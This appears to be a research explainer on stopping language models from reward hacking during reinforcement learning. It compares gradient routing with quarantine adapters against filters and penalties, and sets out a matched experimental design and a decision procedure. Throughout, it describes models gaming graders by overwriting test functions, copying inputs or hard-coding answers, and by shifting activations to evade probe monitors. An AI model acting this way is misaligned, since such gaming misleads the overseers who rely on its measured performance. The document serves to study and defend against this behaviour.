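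The size of that improvement is uncertain. The paper's text gives roughly 16 percentage points, measured on a version of Countdown without the editable files, where hacking is impossible. An appendix table shows a rise of 19 points, from 60.2% before reinforcement learning to 79.2% afterwards, but doesn't specify the version of the task. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the table counts honest solutions on the hackable version, part of the difference could come from the fall in hacking from 4.7% to 1.6%, which freed about 3% of episodes for honest attempts.

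The tests on other programming tasks measure the effect of deletion more directly. These are the scores for honest performance, as the share of problems solved on HumanEval and the average share of hidden tests passed on LeetCode:

| Model | HumanEval | Hackable LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, full model | 67.0% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 68.9% | 31.3% |
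| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | 72.5% | 29.0% |
| Penalty | 70.7% | 25.5% |
| LeetCode anchors only | 75.1% | 46.4% |

Deleting the quarantine adapter raised GRAFT's average score on both tasks, presumably because the model made honest attempts where it would otherwise have hacked. But deletion lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points in the four less familiar prompt formats where the full model hacked about as rarely as it had before training. Because there was almost no extra hacking to remove in those formats, this drop is probably the best available estimate of how much useful skill the quarantine adapter held.

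### Training without anchor updates

On Countdown, GRAFT solved 77.8% of problems without anchor updates and 79.2% with them. The standard errors were 0.5 and 1.0 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The version without anchors also hacked no more than the version with them.

Leaving out the anchor updates reduced performance to near zero in two of the toy tasks and below the untrained model's level in a third. Lost learning alone can't explain this, because if the retained adapter had learned nothing, deleting the quarantine adapter would have restored the untrained model.

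So the retained adapter must have learned something that is harmful when it is used alone. It may have come to rely on the quarantine adapter. The model adds the two adapters' outputs together, so during training the retained adapter can learn to correct for the quarantine adapter. It still makes that correction after the quarantine adapter is deleted, when the correction is no longer needed.

It isn't clear why this didn't happen on Countdown. Qwen3-8B could already solve most of the problems, and training lasted only 200 steps, compared with 500 to 2,000 in the toy tasks. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would become critical on Countdown too with longer training. The Countdown result is therefore a weak reason to leave anchors out.

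### When the model never tries the honest task

Routing can also fail because the full model stops attempting the task. Ward and colleagues showed this with a modified version of the toy `sort` task, in which the model can earn reward by copying a list instead of sorting it.

If the list is 2 8 5 1 9, the correct answer is 1 2 5 8 9. A copy of the original list has two of the five numbers in the right place, which earns 0.4 points for sorting. The faulty grader adds 0.6 points for copying, so the copy earns as much as a perfect answer, and it is much easier to produce.

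Copying earns no bonus on half of the prompts. In the original task, these prompts include an instruction to reply with only the sorted list, which makes them easy to recognize. In the modified task, Ward and colleagues removed the instruction, so the only clue is that the list begins with its largest number. The model didn't learn to use this clue, and it copied every list. Sorting would have earned more on those prompts, but the model never produced a sorted list that training could reinforce.

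GRAFT can't fix this, because it leaves the reward for copying in place while the full model generates the episodes. In the toy tasks, the anchor updates penalize flagged copies, but apparently not enough to teach the retained adapter to sort.

The penalty baseline did slightly better because it removed the incentive to submit exact copies, so the model had reason to learn sorting on more prompts. Suppose a group contains seven flagged copies that score 1 point each and one clumsy but honest attempt that scores 0.6. With a 10-point penalty, the honest attempt has an advantage of about +2.65. Under GRAFT, its advantage is zero because it is the only unflagged episode, while the copies have positive advantages and strengthen the quarantine adapter.

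A filter would drop the seven copies and leave the honest attempt alone in its group, so the model would learn nothing from this group either. But the filter would stop rewarding exact copies from the start of training, so honest attempts would stay common for longer. From groups with several honest attempts, the model would learn to prefer the better ones.

The monitor misses copies with commas, which limits how much filtering would help. A filtered model could still learn to make those copies, and so could a penalized one, which may be why the penalty helped so little. Filtering would probably do somewhat better than routing and no better than a penalty, but nobody has tested it on this task.

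None of the three methods helps once every episode in every group is identical and flagged. The penalty lowers all the rewards equally, the filter removes every episode, and routing has no differences in reward to learn from. A developer would have to intervene earlier or add honest examples.

### Where anchor tasks could come from

Developers may struggle to find an anchor task that can't be hacked. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that a developer can check thoroughly, in the hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones.

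Models can still learn to hack easy tasks, though. When Wong and colleagues left the loophole open but switched to easier programming problems, raising the untrained model's success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. The advantage of easy tasks is that a developer can more realistically close the loopholes, for example by checking answers against hidden tests that the model can't edit.

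Another source is the target task itself, if the developer can identify prompts on which hacking earns nothing. This worked well in the toy tasks, but the researchers had built those prompts and knew which ones were safe. Otherwise, a developer can penalize flagged anchor episodes, as in the main toy experiments. Filtering them out instead would avoid the extra incentive the penalty creates for undetected hacks, but it would still reward those hacks. Nobody has tested this approach.

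The harm from a hackable anchor task depends on how many episodes are anchors and how long training lasts, so a few hackable anchors might do little harm in a short run but a lot in a long one. In the toy model of a hack's growth, an undetected hack took 39 steps to rise from 2% to 50% when every episode could reinforce it. Anchors made up about 6% of the episodes in the Countdown experiment. If the retained adapter learned the hack only from them, the same rise would take about 660 steps, and that run lasted 200. In the toy tasks, where anchors made up a fifth of the episodes, the rise would take about 195 steps.

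For a developer who has plenty of clean tasks, training on them alone is also worth trying. The model trained only on the LeetCode anchors did far better at LeetCode than GRAFT's deployed model, without hacking more, though it gained little on Countdown. Routing is more useful when the clean tasks are too few, or too different from the target, to teach the skill by themselves.

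## Running a matched comparison and choosing a method

Routing handles flagged episodes differently from an ordinary filter, and it also adds a second adapter, trains on anchor episodes and deletes part of what the model learned. No published reinforcement learning experiment separates the effects of these differences. A developer with a hidden test for hacking can separate them on a small model before choosing a method for a large one.

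### The same monitor on different episodes

On a fixed dataset, a developer can give both methods the same flagged examples. In reinforcement learning this works only for the first batch, because the two models soon generate different episodes. The developer should instead use the same monitor classifier, instructions and threshold in both runs.

The monitor's recall can still differ between the runs, because it depends on the mix of hacks. If the filtered model switches to a kind of hack the monitor misses and the routed model doesn't, recall over all hacks falls only in the filtered run. The developer should record this drop but not adjust the threshold to offset it, because it is one of the effects of filtering.

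A probe can score the same text differently once the model's activations have changed. Many earlier studies ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model, whereas Wong and colleagues ran theirs on the model in training. Using a frozen copy keeps the scoring rule identical in both runs, but it doesn't show how shifting activations affect the scores. A developer who plans to use a probe on the model in training should therefore test that version too.

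To simulate random misses, the developer should draw a new random number for every episode. If the draw depended on the episode's text, the monitor would miss the same short answer every time, which would create a small blind spot.

### The training arms

If the developer changes the weight of flagged episodes in GRAFT's quarantine adapter from 2 to 0, GRAFT becomes a filter that trains a spare adapter and then deletes it. This is the fairest filter to compare with routing, because nothing else has to change. The other arms help explain any gap between the two:

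| Arm | Weight of flagged episodes (retained, quarantine) | Anchor updates | One adapter deleted | What the arm isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0, 2 | Yes | Yes | The method under test |
| Filter with spare adapter | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Against routing: the effect of training the quarantine adapter on flagged episodes |
| Filter with anchors | 0, 0 | Yes | No | Against the spare-adapter filter: the effect of deletion |
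| Ordinary filter | 0, 0 | No | No | Against the filter with anchors: the effect of anchor updates |
| Routing without anchors | 0, 2 | No | Yes | Against routing: whether routing needs anchors |
| Unrouted control | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Against routing: the effect of using the flags |
| Penalty | 1, 1, with a lower reward | Yes | No | Against the filter with anchors: the effect of discouraging flagged hacks |
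| Perfect filter | 0, 0, using true labels | Yes | No | Against the filter with anchors: the effect of the monitor's errors |

In arms that keep both adapters, the anchor episodes should run with both switched on, since that is the model the developer would deploy.

The true labels for the perfect filter must cover successful hacks, failed attempts to hack, and correct solutions that overwrite the test function. Otherwise, the filter can fail as Wong and colleagues' error-free filter did.

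Smaller choices in the training code should also match. The filters should use the same group mean and standard deviation as routing, and GRAFT's modified version of Adam. The retained adapter then changes by exactly the same amount in the first update under routing and the spare-adapter filter.

The KL penalty, a loss term that keeps a model close to its starting point, is easy to overlook. Wong and colleagues kept it on the episodes their filter dropped, so those episodes still pulled the model back towards its original behavior. In GRAFT, flagged episodes don't pull the retained adapter back this way, because routing blocks their whole gradient, including the part from the KL penalty. The developer should treat the penalty the same way in every arm or leave it out, as Ward and colleagues did on Countdown.

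Each arm also needs the same number of tuning runs. Ward and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate separately for inoculation prompting on Countdown, so it may have done worse there than it could have.

### Varying one kind of error at a time

Flipping true labels at random, as Wong and colleagues did, lowers recall and raises the false-positive rate together. To see which error matters, a developer can start from a perfect monitor and introduce one fault at a time:

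- random misses, with recall at 50% and then 10%
- a blind spot for a hack that resembles the flagged ones, then for one that doesn't
- false positives on a random 5% of honest episodes, then 40%, then on every solution that uses one particular honest method.

That makes seven monitors. The unrouted control and the perfect filter don't use the monitor, so each needs only one configuration, while the other six arms run with every monitor. With ten seeds per configuration, the full design takes 440 training runs.

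The Countdown runs took 2 to 4 hours each on one H200, a data-center GPU, so a study of 440 such runs would need 880 to 1,760 GPU-hours. Wong and colleagues did 670 runs, at about 8 to 12 GPU-hours each. A developer with a smaller budget could compare only routing and the spare-adapter filter, using a monitor that misses a hack unlike the ones it flags. Neither the toy tasks nor Countdown provided that comparison.

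### What to measure

The main measurement is how often the deployed model hacks according to the hidden test, measured separately for hacks the monitor would flag and hacks it would miss. The developer should also measure both rates in the full model. If the full model rarely produces the unflagged hack either, as on Countdown, the run provides little evidence about whether deletion can remove it.

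Measuring honest performance requires a version of the task in which hacking is impossible, so Wong and colleagues closed the loophole. In evaluation they also replaced the name `run_tests` with one of eleven others, to check that the model hadn't just learned to define a function with that name every time. The best comparison is between saved versions of the models with equal honest performance, as Shilov and colleagues did with English.

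A collapsed run should count as a failure, even if it never hacks. Wong and colleagues had 12 such runs out of 670. In some, the model avoided the monitor by writing trivial code, such as a single line that prints "Hello, world!".

The developer should then repeat the hacking test with prompts that ask for hacks, and include the untrained model for comparison. Several differently worded prompts are better than one, because a model may respond to some wordings and not others.

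The last measurement is how fast hacking returns with further training. In Shilov and colleagues' retraining test, the routed model took 350 steps to relearn biology, while a model treated with RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training, took only 50. Low performance alone therefore doesn't show how thoroughly a method has removed a capability.

*Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation*, a forum post about Cloud and colleagues' work, describes a similar test. The researchers routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments in a model with 700 million parameters. After deletion and brief retraining on virology text, the model's loss was still 0.18 higher on virology, compared with 0.03 on other text. The loss was also higher on virology terms they hadn't routed.

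For reward hacking, the developer could give each deployed model a new adapter, resume training on the faulty grader without a monitor, and count the steps until the model hacks half the time. This count depends partly on how often the model hacks at the start. In the earlier toy model of a hack's growth, a model that starts at 2% takes 39 steps and one that starts at 0.5% takes 53, even if neither has any hidden tendency to hack. Ward and colleagues didn't report such a test.

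### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose the developer wants to tell a 5% hacking rate from a 2% rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent test prompts per arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.02, this is 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 prompts. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that uses the same kind of approximation. With 99 prompts, the number of test tasks in the Terminal Wrench experiment, the chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 2% is about 21%.

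Sampling each prompt several times helps less than adding prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If two answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, eight answers give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The developer would then need about 330 prompts per arm with eight answers each, or about 2,600 answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for this clustering.

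Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If their hacking has a correlation of 0.3 across prompts, about 425 are enough. Testing all 28 pairs of the eight arms increases the number, because a simple correction for that many tests roughly doubles the sample. The developer should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, preferably between unflagged hacking under routing and under the spare-adapter filter.

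*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes useful checks for this kind of experiment. One is to compare two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Another is to include a case with a known effect, and the full model before ablation would work well for this. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. A developer who wants to claim that routing doesn't reduce performance should do the same, because failing to find a loss in a small sample doesn't rule one out.

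Evaluating on more prompts can't make up for too few training runs. It measures one trained model more precisely, but another seed might produce a model that behaves differently. Across the eight GRAFT seeds on Countdown, the deployed model's hacking rate had a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If both arms varied that little, about four seeds per arm would be enough to detect a difference of 3 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would take about 45 per arm.

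Often a run either learns to hack or doesn't, so the developer can only compare how many runs hack in each arm. With three seeds per arm, even if all three runs hacked in one arm and none did in the other, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. With ten seeds per arm, five hacking runs against none would be significant (p = 0.03), but four against none would not (p = 0.09).

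### Choosing a run by what the developer can see

In practice, a developer trains several models and deploys the one that looks best. Among the Countdown baselines, that would have been the penalized model, which hacked in 28% of episodes. Ward and colleagues ranked the runs by:

score = proxy reward − 2 × rate of flagged hacking

A flagged hack lowers this score by 1, since it adds 1 in reward and subtracts 2 as a penalty. An unflagged hack raises it as much as an honest solution does. Suppose one model solves 65% of problems honestly and hacks undetected in another 28%, while a second solves 79% honestly and hacks undetected in 2%. The first scores 0.93 and the second 0.81, so the developer deploys the first. A heavier penalty wouldn't change the choice, because neither model has any flagged hacks.

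The same problem can affect the choice of method, penalty size, learning rate or stopping point. The developer should apply one visible selection rule to every arm before looking at the hidden test, and report both the selected run and the average over all seeds. If the developer also uses the hidden test to select a model for deployment, the final estimate should come from a separate set of hidden problems.

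### Using one monitor for routing and another for the reward

Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some to change the reward and others for routing, but they did not test this.

A sensible way to divide monitors between lowering the reward and routing is by how easy each is to fool. A simple rule that detects any overwritten test function is hard to evade, so it can lower the reward with little risk. A language-model judge is easier to fool, so it is better suited to routing, where fooling it doesn't increase an episode's reward.

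If both monitors flag an episode, it should update the retained adapter as an ordinary penalized episode would. If it updated only the quarantine adapter, its negative advantage would teach only that adapter to avoid the hack, and deleting the adapter would remove what it learned. The penalty may also leave the quarantine adapter with fewer hacks to learn from. If the penalty on overwrites leads the model to hard-code answers instead, routing will work only if the judge catches a good share of the hard-coded answers. These points are all inferences from how GRAFT works.

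Ward and colleagues tested one combination that needs only a single monitor, the penalized anchors in the toy tasks. The developer can adjust the balance between target and anchor episodes. With no target episodes, the method becomes an ordinary reward penalty.

### A decision procedure

1. Run a short training run without any intervention, and audit which hacks emerge and how many of each kind the monitor flags. This is an inference from the swapped `addition` task, where routing failed when the monitor missed the more common hack.

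2. If the monitor catches nearly all hacks and attempted hacks, and flags little honest work, use a penalty or a filter. Wong and colleagues' tests support a penalty when the labels are accurate. That a filter would work as well if it also dropped attempted hacks is an inference. With a probe, prefer the filter, which avoided the shift in activations in their tests.

3. If the monitor misses the dominant hack, close the loophole or improve the monitor first. Tests show that routing can fail here, and it is an inference that filtering would too. The hacks from the pilot run can help train a better monitor. Wong and colleagues tested this by training a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs and using it for a penalty. It suppressed hacking when they repeated those runs and also with new seeds, though with new seeds the model's activations still shifted to lower the probe's scores.

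4. If the monitor misses hacks at random, or the missed hacks closely resemble common flagged ones, prefer routing. Tests against a filter support this for random misses in supervised training and for similar hacks in small reinforcement learning tasks. If the missed hacks are unlike the flagged ones but much rarer, routing is still worth trying. Countdown supports that choice over a penalty, but preferring it to a filter is an inference.

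5. Before routing, look for anchor tasks that the model can't hack. If there are none, use penalized anchors, which worked in the toy tasks. Leaving anchors out is a risky choice for a long run, judging by the toy tasks.

6. Decide how much honest performance is worth giving up, then measure the loss in a pilot run. If routing loses more than that, or the monitor flags a large share of honest work, use a filter. This is an inference. If honest solutions are too rare for either method to reinforce, add easier problems, which reduced hacking in Wong and colleagues' tests without routing.

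7. If there is no usable monitor, try inoculation prompting, which matched GRAFT in the Countdown test where half of the prompts allowed hacking. Routing without labels is less well supported. The researcher behind *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* sees a place for it when nobody can label unknown hacks, but reports that it suppresses hacking less than routing with labels.
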